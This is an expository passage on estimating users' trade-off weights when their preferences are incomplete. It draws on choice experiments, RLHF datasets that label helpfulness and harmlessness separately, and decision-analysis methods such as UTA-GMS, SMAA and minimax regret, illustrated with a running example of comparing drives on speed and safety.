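Estimates of how many people have gaps in their preferences vary widely with the method. Nielsen and Rigotti cite early experiments by Michèle Cohen and colleagues, in which about 10% of subjects showed indecision when doing so meant that the experimenter would choose for them. In a 2015 experiment by Robin Cubitt and colleagues, 87% marked themselves unsure somewhere in a list of choices between a gamble and rising sums of money. Such lists usefully give a range, as the gamble between B and D did for the user with weights from 0.45 to 0.60. But Cubitt and colleagues based payments only on the switching point that each subject named within the range, so nobody lost money by exaggerating the range. In *An Experimental Test of Indecisiveness in Choice*, Feldman and Zhou (2022) registered a design that uses lists with deferral to estimate each person's utility as a range.

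Some people's answers may not fit any range of weights. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) finds both incomplete and intransitive preferences in the same data on choice under uncertainty. A set of weight vectors can represent incomplete preferences, but not a cycle such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. According to the paper, models that allow both incomplete preferences and cycles are coherent in principle, but nobody has yet tested one against data in the form that standard theories of risk use.

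### Asking for the weights directly

How much a user says speed matters depends on how one asks. This is a problem if one uses the answer to calculate a ranking of A against C when the user can't rank them.

In 1988, Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Paul Slovic showed that people can express one preference when choosing between two options and another when matching them. In one problem, a government could cut annual road deaths from about 600 to 500 for $55 million, or to 570 for $12 million. About two thirds of people chose the more expensive programme, which saves 70 more lives for an extra $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Another group saw the same programmes without the $55 million figure and filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. More than 90% wrote a figure below $55 million, which implies that they should prefer the cheaper programme when the other costs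 $55 million.

This is called the prominence effect, because the objective that people consider more important gets more weight when they choose than when they match. It could also happen with the drives. Suppose a user picks C over A because safety seems most important. That choice implies a speed weight below 1/2. When asked what safety score would make a drive with a speed score of 9 as good as C, the user says 1. That answer implies a speed weight of 8/15, or about 0.53, so no weight vector fits both answers, even though each is reasonable on its own.

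*Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete* (2018) counts the difference between choice and matching as evidence that people lack a clear preference between some pairs. One could keep the completeness assumption by studying only choices, as the psychologist Duncan Luce did. This can work for an algorithm that only has to predict choices. But if the weights are meant to represent what the user cares about, there is no obvious reason to ignore the matches.

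Estimated weights can also be wrong because people don't adjust them enough when the range of available scores changes, as Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber found in 1993. Decision analysts often define a weight as the value of moving from the worst available score to the best. If a point of speed and a point of safety are worth the same, and both scores run from 2 to 9, each objective gets a weight of 1/2. If every available drive now scores 8 or 9 for safety, moving from worst to best gains one point of safety, compared with seven of speed, so the weight on safety should fall to 1/8. A user who still said 1/2 would be treating a point of safety as worth seven points of speed.

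The way objectives are listed also affects their weights. In 1988 Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt asked people to weight three objectives, which the researchers split into three to six more specific ones. People gave more total weight to the objectives that were described in more detail, and this happened with several ways of asking. As an extreme case, suppose a user gives speed and safety half the weight each. If the designer replaces safety with braking, following distance and lane keeping, and the user again weights everything equally, safety's total rises to three quarters, although the user's concern for safety hasn't changed.

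Questions about features can change the choice that follows. In another of Dhar's studies, 190 students chose between two products, some after first rating how much each feature made them want each product. Rating the features raised the share who declined to choose by 17 percentage points on average, apparently by making the products seem more equally attractive. Practice at trading features against money, however, made people's deferrals depend less on how close the products were. Asking users for weights may therefore help create the weights it is meant to measure, or may leave users less able to choose.

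### From gambles to drives

Fairly strong evidence suggests that some refusals to choose between small gambles or consumer goods are deliberate. People pay to avoid choosing, and they answer "I don't know" and "the same" for different kinds of pairs. The studies are much less able to distinguish incomplete preferences from an unwillingness to spend effort, and none of them shows how often people would refuse with drives. The 3% figure comes from gambles with two stated payoffs, many of which Nielsen and Rigotti picked because they expected them to be hard to rank. When the payoffs took work to figure out, the rate for a single pair rose to about half.

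Judging a long behaviour of a machine differs from the choices in these experiments in several ways. The user isn't given the behaviour's score on each objective. They have to watch the drive, remember the dangerous moment near the start, and decide how safe the whole drive was before they can weigh safety against speed. If they leave the answer blank, the difficulty could lie in any of these steps. The user may also have nothing at stake, unlike a participant who will take home the headset. And a gap in attitudes to risk isn't necessarily a gap in the weights on speed and safety, though the two have the same mathematical form.

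A direct test would use drives with known scores and show people the same conflict pairs twice, some days apart. If a stable range of weights causes the refusals, the thresholds of the refused pairs should fall between the same two limits both times, and a small improvement to one drive should rarely produce an answer. If fatigue or a poor view of the road causes them, the refused pairs should vary between sessions and sometimes include dominance pairs like B and D.

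## Records of human judgements on separate objectives

The large records most similar to a test with drives come from training language models. Developers pay people to compare pairs of responses, which take the place of drives, and a few projects have asked for judgements on separate objectives as well as overall judgements. These records are relevant to the claim that Mu, Luan and Jia start from, that people can compare two behaviours on a single objective but find it hard to rank them overall.

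### Helpfulness and harmlessness judged separately

In *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), annotators judged a language model's responses to questions, many of them chosen to provoke harmful replies. Annotators checked each response against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked responses to the same question by helpfulness and, independently, by harmlessness. In the paper's example, where somebody asks how to become a serial killer, the response that answers in full is more helpful and the refusal is more harmless.

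For comparison, Dai and colleagues also collected a single overall preference on the responses from their first round. Annotators agreed with each other 69.00% of the time on helpfulness, 66.53% on safety and 61.65% on overall preference.

When a question has only two possible answers, two annotators answering at random would agree half the time. If each annotator independently gives the right answer with probability p, two of them agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 69% then means that each is right about 81% of the time, and 61.65% means about 74%. This supports the claim, though the difference is modest and the separate questions were not easy either.

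But the claim is about what one person can do, and these rates measure agreement between people. Two annotators may both find the overall question easy and still disagree because one of them cares more about safety. A small amount of disagreement about priorities could produce the whole drop. Suppose the two objectives conflict on 54% of pairs, annotators judge whichever objective they put first with 80% accuracy, and four in five of them put the same objective first. Two annotators would then agree 62% of the time, even though nobody found the overall question harder. Separating these explanations would require repeated answers from the same person.

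The researchers also checked at least a tenth of the work. They approved at least 90% of the separate judgements but less than 80% of the overall ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because 90% was also their threshold for accepting a batch. And if two annotators each match the researchers on 90% of pairs, they must match each other on at least 80%, well above the 69% agreement rate. Presumably the check was more lenient than answering the questions afresh, or the agreement rates include work that had not yet passed the check.

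Judging one objective at a time also took training. Early on, Dai and colleagues found that annotators could have trouble with "artificially decoupled" criteria, so they wrote guides with examples and kept only 70 of about 200 candidate annotators. The guidelines in *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a later project that includes images, show how artificial the separation can be. Annotators rate helpfulness from 0 to 3 and must ignore safety completely, so a detailed response should score fairly high even if it raises ethical concerns, and a bare refusal scores 0. High agreement under such rules partly shows that annotators can follow them, and a car owner without guidelines might not separate speed from safety as clearly.

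Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) followed up in *PKU-SafeRLHF* with 166,800 comparisons, and collected both separate and overall preferences on the same pairs. More than 28 annotators worked jointly with an AI system, so the records are not purely human. Models trained on the separate judgements beat the same models before this training on helpfulness in 87–88% of comparisons, against 81–84% for models trained on the overall judgements. On harmlessness, the ranges were 86.5–94.0% and 86.1–88.6%. However, the two sets of models were also trained with different algorithms, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from collecting separate judgements.

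*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) finds that reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness do not consistently match models trained on one objective. But on several adversarial tests of helpfulness, the model trained on harmlessness did better than the one trained on helpfulness. This suggests that the two kinds of label overlap, and that annotators' harmlessness rankings also contain some information about quality.

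### How often the rankings conflict

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, found that the more helpful response was the less harmless one in 53.83% of pairs in BeaverTails, a sister dataset whose annotation scheme Dai and colleagues adopted. *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) attributes the labels to the data that Dai and colleagues released, so the figure probably also applies to Safe RLHF.

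Two unrelated rankings would conflict on half of all pairs, so helpfulness and harmlessness are only slightly opposed in this sample. Annotators' mistakes move the measured conflict rate closer to one half. If their errors are independent and they are as accurate as estimated above, a true rate of 61% would be measured as 54%. The rate also depends heavily on the questions, because a request for something like a soup recipe rarely forces a choice between helpfulness and harmlessness.

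Conflicts are much rarer in HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses on five attributes. Li and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs and found conflicts in 11.86% of pairs when they used three attributes, 15.89% with four and 17.94% with five. If the attributes were independent, the rates would be 75%, 87.5% and about 94%. A response that people rate as more correct is usually also more helpful and more coherent.

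Separate rankings don't show how to resolve conflicts between helpfulness and harmlessness, so Dai and colleagues had to set the trade-off another way. They set a ceiling on the average harm score and trained the model to be as helpful as possible below it. In effect, the algorithm maximizes a weighted sum with a weight of λ/(1 + λ) on harmlessness, and raises λ whenever the average harm exceeds the ceiling. The weight therefore depends on a ceiling the researchers chose, and no annotator stated a trade-off.

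Some conflict pairs would be much more useful than others for finding the trade-off people would make. *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) separates genuine trade-offs from conflicts between responses of the same kind. Its numerical scores appear to come from models rather than people. In one pair, a response that gives out a senator's address gains 10.09 points of helpfulness over a refusal and loses 45.38 of harmlessness. The method of cuts from the earlier drives shows that this response is preferred only if the weight on helpfulness is above 0.82. In another pair, on phishing, a response that refuses but offers legitimate guidance gains 16.87 points of helpfulness over a bare refusal and loses 6.19 of harmlessness, so it is preferred if the weight is above 0.27. Someone who chooses the refusal in the first pair and the guidance in the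 second has a helpfulness weight between 0.27 and 0.82, in these units.

### Five ratings and an overall preference

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) provides data closer to what is needed to estimate weights. Annotators rated two responses from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They then said which response was better overall, and whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They could not choose a tie, because Wang and colleagues wanted to discourage them from avoiding a decision, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Three to five people judged most pairs.

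Annotators at first agreed only moderately on the overall preference, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.489. (Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and this version penalizes large disagreements more heavily.) Wang and colleagues then kept the three most similar answers for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where those three were more than two points apart on the scale from −3 to 3, which raised kappa to 0.843. Dropping pairs whose average rounded to zero raised it further to 0.878, above the 0.791 for helpfulness ratings in the original HelpSteer2 data.

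The overall judgement comes out as more reliable than the judgement of one attribute, which appears to contradict the claim, but much of this difference comes from the filtering. If five people answer, at least three must favour the same response, and answers on the same side are never more than two points apart. Five people answering at random would therefore always pass the first filter. "Helpfulness" is also so broad here that rating it is close to giving an overall judgement.

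The overall question picked up differences that the ratings missed. When two responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators still consistently preferred one in 45.5% of cases. A five-point scale is coarse, so two responses that both deserve a 3 may not be equally good.

### From overall preferences to weights

With ratings and overall preferences for the same pairs, one can estimate weights by regression. For each pair of drives, subtract the second drive's scores from the first's and fit

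strength of preference = b₀ + b₁ × (speed difference) + b₂ × (safety difference) + error.

Least squares finds the coefficients that minimise the sum of squared errors. The constant b₀ accounts for any tendency to favour the response in one position. In HelpSteer2-Preference, the response shown second won 41.6% of the time and the one shown first 36.5%. If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, dividing each by their sum gives the weight vector. A negative coefficient, which verbosity could easily have, means that people prefer less of the attribute, so the designer has to reverse its scale before calculating the weights.

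Take a user with equal weights whose strength of preference is twice the difference in overall score. The six answers are:

| Pair | Speed difference | Safety difference | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | −4 | −1 |
| B and C | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| A and C | 7 | −7 | 0 |
| A and D | 4 | −2 | 2 |
| C and D | −3 | 5 | 2 |
| B and D | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Least squares without a constant gives b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the speed weight is 0.5. Without a tie option, the user would have to favour either A or C slightly, and the estimate would move to 0.52 or 0.48. One forced answer changes the estimate little here, partly because the other five answers contain no error.

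Safe RLHF and its successor record only which response won on each objective. Logistic regression can handle such records by fitting the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between the chances of the two answers. Suppose annotators give an overall preference for each pair. When one response is more helpful and the other is safer, they choose the more helpful one 30% of the time. When one response is better on both objectives, they choose it 90% of the time. The log-odds are −0.85 and 2.20. If h and s are the coefficients for helpfulness and safety, then h − s = −0.85 and h + s = 2.20. This gives h = 0.68 and s = 1.52, or a weight of 0.69 on safety when the weights are scaled to sum to 1.

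PKU-SafeRLHF has the shared pairs that this calculation requires. But the result would be a weight on winning the safety comparison, regardless of the margin, rather than a weight on each point of safety. It might also reflect the instructions more than the annotators' own preferences, because Ji and colleagues condensed guidelines for several criteria into the single question.

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.90 between overall preference and helpfulness alone, rather than a coefficient for each of the five attributes. Differences in helpfulness therefore account for about 81% of the variation in overall preference (0.90 squared). This percentage is not the weight of helpfulness, because an attribute can predict overall preference well by varying with other things that people care about.

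### Correlated attributes and narrow samples

Suppose two attributes have differences with the same spread, scaled to one, and a correlation of r across n pairs. If the errors have variance σ², the variance of the estimated gap between the coefficients is

Var(b₁ − b₂) = 2σ² / [n(1 − r)].

The weights depend on this gap. If the correlation r between two attributes is 0.9, estimating the gap takes ten times as many pairs as it would with uncorrelated attributes, for the same precision. Two attributes with this correlation conflict on only about 14% of pairs if the differences follow a bell curve, so some of HelpSteer's attributes are probably this strongly correlated. A negative r makes the estimate more precise. These results are the regression version of the earlier finding that information about the weights comes from conflict pairs.

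A different problem, which more data won't fix, arises when one attribute includes another. People presumably find a response more helpful partly because it is correct. If the regression includes both ratings, the coefficient on correctness measures only what correctness adds when helpfulness is held fixed, so it could be close to zero even if the annotators care a great deal about correctness. Annotators also rated the attributes just before giving their overall preference, and may have adjusted one to fit the other.

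A narrow sample of pairs can leave the weights undetermined. If the user had compared only B with D, where the strength is 3, the fit would require b₁ + 2b₂ = 3. Coefficients of 1 and 1 satisfy this, as do 3 and 0, or 0 and 1.5, so the speed weight could be anything from 0 to 1. HelpSteer2-Preference excludes unsafe content, so no analysis of it could show how much safety its annotators would give up for a more helpful answer. The Safe RLHF data have plenty of unsafe content, but a weight estimated from questions about crime may not apply to ordinary requests. If the true trade-off is curved, as in the earlier square-root example, each sample gives the slope only in its own region.

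Developers can avoid having to weight separate objectives by asking for one broad judgement. A reward model that Wang and colleagues trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0 on RewardBench, a standard test of such models, compared with 92.4 for one trained on all five attributes. With the first model, nobody has to decide how to combine five numbers, but it can't be adjusted for a user who wants a different combination.

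### What projects do with unsettled pairs

Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly between tied options and dropped the pairs that people could not compare. Drago and colleagues object that dropping such pairs treats every failure to choose as irrational.

Wang and colleagues did not allow ties as answers, and they later removed the pairs whose average answer rounded to zero, about 22% of pairs. Once widely spread answers are excluded, the average of three answers can round to zero only if all three are slight preferences, split two to one, so these pairs look like near-ties. Conflicting priorities would more often produce strong preferences in opposite directions, which the filter on spread is more likely to remove. The final dataset of 7,118 pairs includes neither kind, although pairs that reflect conflicting priorities would be more informative about trade-offs.

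Pairs with separate labels can end up as ties without anyone calling them that. Li and colleagues examine a simple method that trains a language model on each objective's comparisons and adds the losses, multiplied by the weights. If w is the weight on speed and P is the model's probability of preferring A to C, the loss for this pair is

−w log P − (1 − w) log(1 − P),

which is lowest at P = w. With equal weights, the method therefore aims for a coin toss, exactly as if a person had declared a tie. It aims for a coin toss between A and B as well, although B has the higher overall score. The labels record who won on each objective but not by how much, so the method can't distinguish the two pairs.

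To test how conflicts affect training, Li and colleagues built equal-sized datasets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of pairs were in conflict. More conflict led to worse results on both objectives, and at 90% one method hardly improved on the untrained model. Fewer conflict pairs also meant a narrower range of trade-offs between the trained models, which is a drawback of discarding them. Their remedy is to have the model write a third response that it estimates to be better than both originals on every objective. This raised the average helpfulness and harmlessness rewards on BeaverTails by 2.1 and 3.0. A response that dominates the others gives the model something to imitate, but it provides no information about anyone's weights.

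Real ties are easier to keep. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Jinghong Chen and colleagues, 2025), mentioned earlier, reports that a tie model let developers keep tied pairs without the usual loss in tests on machine translation and summarization. This result is a good reason to stop discarding ties, but it is not evidence about refusals caused by conflict.

### An order of priority instead of weights

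Doctors face the same kind of conflict. A higher dose of radiation is more effective against a tumour but does more damage to surrounding tissue, and the patient who best matches a donated organ may not have waited longest. *Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) models such decisions by ranking objectives in order of priority, so that an objective matters only if the options are nearly equal on every objective ranked above it.

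Each objective has a threshold, as in Rao and Kupper's tie model, and smaller differences usually don't count. With two objectives, the chance of preferring x to y is

P(x better on the first) + P(no real difference on the first) × P(x better on the second).

The algorithm's only input is which option the decision-maker preferred and how often. From this it learns the reward function for each objective, the thresholds, the amount of noise and the order of priority. Older methods needed a list of attributes and learned only their order.

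Suppose a user compares drives by safety first, and by speed only when their safety scores differ by less than 2.5 points. Without noise, this user ranks the drives C, B, A, D. A comes above D because they differ by only two points on safety and A is faster. Any speed weight between 1/3 and 3/7 gives the same ranking, so the ranking of these four drives doesn't reveal whether the user has priorities or weights.

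Comparisons with other drives can produce a cycle that no weight vector fits. Let drive E score 4 for speed and 7 for safety, and let drive F score 6 and 5. The user prefers E to C because E is faster and the difference in safety is too small to count, and prefers F to E for the same reason. But the user prefers C to F because C is four points safer. An algorithm that assumes weights would have to treat at least one of these answers as a mistake.

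Hüyük and colleagues illustrate the method with two applications, one "inspired by cancer treatment" and the other by organ transplantation. They say that the method finds the priority order closest to the preferences and does not assume that it fits them exactly. It would return an order even for a doctor who trades objectives off at a steady rate, so a good fit is weak evidence that doctors think in priorities. Repeated cycles like the one among C, E and F would be much stronger evidence.

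## Decision analysis with a set of weights

Regression on overall preferences produces a single weight vector, even when the annotators left some preferences unsettled. Decision analysts, who advise people on choices such as whom to hire or how to develop a harbour, often keep the whole set of feasible weights and work out which choices remain good across it. For the user who won't rank A against B or C, the other four answers restrict the speed weight w to between 3/7 and 5/8, but the program still has to pick a drive.

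### One fitted function or all of them

Ordinal regression infers values that could have produced a user's ranking of a few familiar options. The classic version is UTA, which Jacquet-Lagrèze and Siskos introduced in *Assessing a set of additive utility functions for multicriteria decision-making* (1982). In UTA, the user ranks all of these options, with ties allowed. Each objective has a piecewise linear value curve that never falls as the score rises. Each curve is zero at the worst score, and the values at the best scores sum to one across the objectives. An option's overall value U is the sum of its values on all the curves.

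A linear programme, a type of optimization problem that computers solve quickly, then looks for curves that reproduce the ranking. It allows each option a two errors, σ⁺(a) and σ⁻(a), and minimizes their total, subject to

U(a) + σ⁺(a) − σ⁻(a) ≥ U(b) + σ⁺(b) − σ⁻(b) + ε

whenever b comes directly below a in the ranking, where ε is a tiny positive number. For a tie, the two sides must be equal and there is no ε. If the total error is zero, at least one set of curves fits. Otherwise the analyst can add more pieces to the curves, ask the user to revise the ranking, or settle for a close fit.

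With one straight piece per objective, running from 0 to 10, UTA's value function is a weighted sum. The user can't place A in a complete ranking, so the user gives UTA only the ranking B, C, D. Any w between 3/7 and 5/8 fits this ranking without error, and the linear programme provides no basis for choosing among these weights. But A may come first, second or third, depending on which weight the software returns.

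One way to choose a single weight is to maximize the smallest gap between ranked options. For the drives, this gives w = 8/15, or about 0.53, where B leads C and C leads D by 0.73 points each. Like any single weight, this one adds rankings that the user never gave. *PREF-XAI* (2026), a paper on learning how people rank explanations of a machine-learning model, warns that a single arbitrary weight vector may misrepresent the user. It also tries sampling many compatible vectors and keeping every option that comes first under at least one of them. For the drives, that would keep A and B.

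Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński (2008), in *Ordinal regression revisited*, keep all the compatible value functions. Their method, UTA-GMS, also accepts a partial ranking, so the user can add that A is better than D. It reports two relations:

- a is *necessarily* at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for every compatible function.
- a is *possibly* at least as good as b if U(a) ≥ U(b) for at least one.

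For each pair, the software solves two linear programmes, one for the smallest possible value of U(a) − U(b) and one for the largest. If the curves are straight lines, A's lead over D is at least 0.57 points, so the preference for A over D is necessary. A's lead over B runs from −1 to 0.375, and its lead over C from −1 to 1.75, so either order is possible in both pairs. Before the user answers any questions, the necessary relation is just dominance. Each answer about a conflict pair adds to it, and may also determine the order of pairs that the user never saw. With straight lines, the ranking B, C, D is enough to show that A is better than D, although A isn't in it.

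UTA-GMS normally allows any curve that never falls, including those of the earlier user whose value was a sum of square roots. For these four drives, it can also fit the user who judged each drive by its worse score, whose answers no weight vector could fit. But when more functions are allowed, fewer comparisons hold for all of them. The ranking B, C, D no longer implies that A is better than D, because extra speed above 6 might be worth nothing to the user while the step from 2 to 4 on safety is worth a lot.

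The main objection to necessary preferences is that they may settle little more than dominance does when there are many objectives and the user has made few comparisons. *Explaining robust additive utility models by sequences of preference swaps* (2015) calls the approach conservative. Greco and colleagues intend the user to review the necessary ranking and add comparisons until it is decisive enough, but if the user can't make any more comparisons, the gaps in the ranking will remain.

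Contradictory answers need separate treatment because no function fits them and both relations become meaningless. Greco and colleagues give each answer a binary variable that cancels the answer when set to 1, and minimize the number of cancellations. If the user had also chosen D over B by mistake, the software would identify that answer as the smallest set to remove. It can then search for other sets, so that the user can decide which answer to withdraw.

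Users can also grade their answers by confidence. In a hypothetical example, a chief executive confidently ranks four job candidates whose interviews he attended, and less confidently adds a fifth whose interview he missed. The software derives one necessary ranking from the confident answers alone and a fuller one from all the answers. For the drives, a user could record a tentative preference for B over A without making it as binding as the preference for B over D.

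### How many weights put each drive first

Stochastic acceptability analysis searches for the weights that would make each option the best. Lahdelma, Hokkanen and Salminen (1998), in *SMAA*, designed it for decision makers who have stated no preferences, but analysts can also restrict it to the weights that fit a user's answers.

The computer draws a weight vector at random, ranks the options under it, and repeats this thousands of times. *Multiple criteria hierarchy process for sorting problems under uncertainty* (2019) explains how to draw n weights uniformly. One draws n − 1 random numbers between 0 and 1, sorts them together with 0 and 1, and uses the gaps between neighbours as the weights. To impose limits, one discards the draws that break them. For the drives, this would discard about four in five draws, and far more with many objectives and answers. *Deck of Cards method for Hierarchical,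 Robust and Stochastic Ordinal Regression* (2024) instead uses hit-and-run sampling, which moves from one feasible vector to the next in random directions.

With only two objectives, the exact shares are easy to calculate. This is how often each drive takes each place if w is spread evenly from 3/7 to 5/8:

| Drive | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3/11 (27%) | 4/11 (36%) | 4/11 (36%) | 0 |
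| B | 8/11 (73%) | 3/11 (27%) | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 4/11 (36%) | 7/11 (64%) | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | all |

An option's acceptability index is the share of weights that rank it first. Its central weight vector is the average of those weights, which gives speed a weight of 0.50 for B and about 0.60 for A. Its confidence factor is the probability that it ranks first at its central weights when the scores are uncertain. B leads A by half a point at B's central weights, but A leads B by only 0.19 points at A's, so a modest error in measuring safety could reverse the order there.

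Hokkanen, Lahdelma and Salminen (1999), in *A multiple criteria decision model for analyzing and choosing*, used the method on plans for Helsinki's cargo harbour, where they could not use the decision makers' preferences. They described each plan by the typical weights that would lead to choosing it. This seems a good use of central weights, because politicians can judge whether the weights are reasonable without having to supply their own.

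The shares also help compare pairs that necessary preference does not rank. *Deck of Cards* combines the two approaches and reports how often one option beats another. Among the drives, B beats A on 73% of the feasible weights, and A beats C on 64%. Ordering the drives by average place gives B, A, C, D. *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* (2026) traces this method to Lahdelma and Salminen's *SMAA-2* (2001).

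These percentages depend on the distribution from which the computer draws the weights, and treating all weights as equally likely is a fairly strong assumption. With no answers from the user and safety scored out of ten, A and C are each best for 43% of the weights and B for 14%. If the designers score safety out of 100 and again spread the weights evenly, C is best for 88%, A for 7% and B for 5%.

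*Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (2023) addresses this problem by deriving the distribution from the user's own answers. Having some answers also helps because, within the interval from 3/7 to 5/8, the same change of units moves B's share only from 73% to 78%. Even so, 73% is the chance that B is best only if the user has an exact weight and a uniform distribution is a fair guess about it. If the user's preferences are incomplete, 73% is just the share of the interval where B is best.

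The index also doesn't measure how far an option falls behind the leader. When the user has given no answers, B has the lowest acceptability of the three drives on the Pareto front, but it is never far behind. A and C come first more often, but each can be 7 points behind.

### The greatest possible loss

Minimax regret depends only on those margins. The regret of an option at a given weight is the best available overall score at that weight minus the option's own score. *Regret Minimizing Equilibria and Mechanisms for Games with Strict Type Uncertainty* (2012) describes the maximum regret as what a person would lose if an adversary could pick their true utility function from the feasible set. The rule is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.

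Under linear scalarization, the largest loss always occurs at a corner of the feasible weight set, so with two objectives it is enough to check the two ends of the weight interval.

| Drive chosen | Regret at w = 3/7 | Regret at w = 5/8 | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| C | 0 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| D | 1.57 | 1.75 | 1.75 |

So B is the choice, and the user loses at most 0.375 points on a ten-point scale by taking it, even though nobody knows whether A or B is best. If that loss is small enough to ignore, there is no need to learn more about w. *RIGA* (2023) uses this as a stopping rule and questions the user until the smallest maximum regret falls below a tolerance. If the user said that B is better than A, the maximum regret for B would drop to zero, although w could still be anything from 3/7 to 4/7.

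Another cautious rule is to choose the option with the best worst-case score. *Robust Active Preference Elicitation* (2020) studies both this rule and minimax regret, which can select different options. Suppose only A and D are available and w could be anything from 0 to 1. The worst score is 2 for A and 4 for D, so the worst-case rule selects D. But A scores at most 2 points below D, while D can score 4 points below A, so minimax regret selects A. Minimax regret seems better when the uncertainty is about the user's values, since a low score is no reason to reject an option if the alternative would score even lower.

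The regret rule can still be too cautious. Suppose A, C and D are available, and the user has given no answers. A and C can each fall 7 points short of the best drive, and D at most 5, so the rule selects D, even though no weight vector puts D first among the three. Without C, the rule would have selected A, so adding a drive it doesn't select has changed its choice. A designer with good evidence that the user cares mostly about speed would be foolish to ignore it and pick D.

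*UCP-Networks* (2013) defends minimax regret more narrowly, as reasonable when there is no information about how likely the different weights are. In practice, asking the user to compare A and C would remove the problem, because whichever drive they preferred would then be best at every remaining weight. The rule works worst when the user has said almost nothing about their preferences, which is a reason to get an answer before relying on it.

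The rule's choice also depends on the units, even though it uses no distribution. With all four drives available and before the user has answered any questions, it selects B if safety is scored out of ten. If safety is scored out of 100 and the weights must still sum to one, it selects C, because the same loss of safety is ten times as many points. After the user's four answers, it selects B on both scales.

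### Weights from a ranking of objectives

Sometimes a user can say only which objective matters most, which second, and so on. Rank-order centroid weights convert this ranking into numbers. As *Generalized Ordinal Priority Approach for Multi-Attribute Decision-Making under Incomplete Preference Information* (2024) gives the formula, the objective in place r out of K gets the weight

(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/K) / K.

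Averaging all the weight vectors that respect the ranking gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25 for two objectives, and about 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11 for three. For example, if speed matters more than safety, the weight on speed, w, lies between 0.5 and 1, and the middle of that range is 0.75. Speed "matters more" if going from the worst available score to the best, which is 7 points on both objectives, is worth more for speed than for safety.

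The result is poor for this user. A speed weight of 0.75 selects A, but it lies outside the interval from 3/7 to 5/8 and ranks D above C, contrary to what the user said. Ranking safety first gives a speed weight of 0.25, which selects C, so the formula can never select B, the drive that both acceptability and regret support. The four answers also don't establish which objective matters more, because the interval contains 1/2.

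Barron and Barrett point out in *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996) that the formula extends to other partial information about the weights. For this user, averaging over the feasible interval instead gives 0.53 and selects B.

They also tested how well three such formulas pick the best option, and found all three surprisingly effective and the centroid the most accurate. The example of the drives suggests why approximate weights do so well. If the user's true w is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the centroid's choice of A is right 86% of the time. When A is the wrong choice, B is better by at most half a point.

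But a simulation that draws true weights evenly from those that fit the ranking favours the centroid, because the centroid is the average of those weights. Burk and Nehring, in *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis*, compared eight methods against a large sample of weights that analysts had elicited from people. The centroid did relatively poorly. The sum reciprocal method, another rank-based formula, came closest on average, and a method that gives each objective 0.716 times the weight of the one ranked above it did as well on three of the four measures. With two objectives, that ratio gives weights of 0.58 and 0.42, which are much more even than the centroid's 0.75 and 0.25. However, their main measure was distance from the elicited weights, and a method can be further from the true weights and still select the same option.

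Judging the ratios between weights may be worth the extra effort if a user can do it. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements with random errors and found that ratio judgements led to better decisions than rankings did at some levels of error.

### Ratio judgements with missing entries

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, users judge how many times better one option is than another and how many times more important one objective is than another. These ratios fill a square table called a pairwise comparison matrix. A full matrix for 15 items takes 105 judgements, so analysts often have to work with missing entries.

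Calvo Pascual and Mazurek (2026), in *Adaptive pairwise preference elicitation for decision support*, set out the usual method. Write a_ij for the stated ratio between items i and j. Each item gets a number x_i, and the fit minimizes the sum of

(log a_ij − (x_i − x_j))²

over the answered pairs. The item's priority is exp(x_i), divided by the total so that the priorities sum to one. There is a unique solution exactly when the answered pairs link all the items, directly or through others. Suppose a user says that speed counts as much as safety and that safety counts twice as much as comfort. The weights are then 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the missing ratio of speed to comfort must be two. If the user hadn't compared speed with anything, its weight could be any number at all.

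Priorities can be calculated once the compared pairs link all the items, but the user's preferences may still be incomplete. The user with the range of weights is willing to compare four pairs, which together link all four drives. If the user gave ratios for those pairs, the fit would also produce a ratio for A and B, a trade-off the user refused to make.

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek contribute a rule for choosing which missing comparison to ask for next when the user only needs to find the best option. The program starts from comparisons that link all the options, computes the priorities and ranks the options. It then asks the user to compare the leader with the highest-ranked option not yet compared with it, updates the ranking, and repeats. Once the leader has been compared with every other option, the program moves on to the option in second place.

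An analogy with electrical circuits explains why it helps to compare two options directly. If each answered comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1, the uncertainty about the gap between two options is proportional to the resistance R between them. Comparing them directly reduces R to R/(1 + R), a larger reduction than any other single question can give. For example, two options linked only by a chain of three comparisons have a resistance of 3 between them, and a direct comparison reduces it to 0.75.

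The simulation covered 1,000 users in each of nine settings. The table shows how often each rule found the truly best of 15 options after 30 of the 105 comparisons, when the typical error in a ratio was about 16%, 35% or 65%.

| How the program picks questions | 16% error | 35% error | 65% error |
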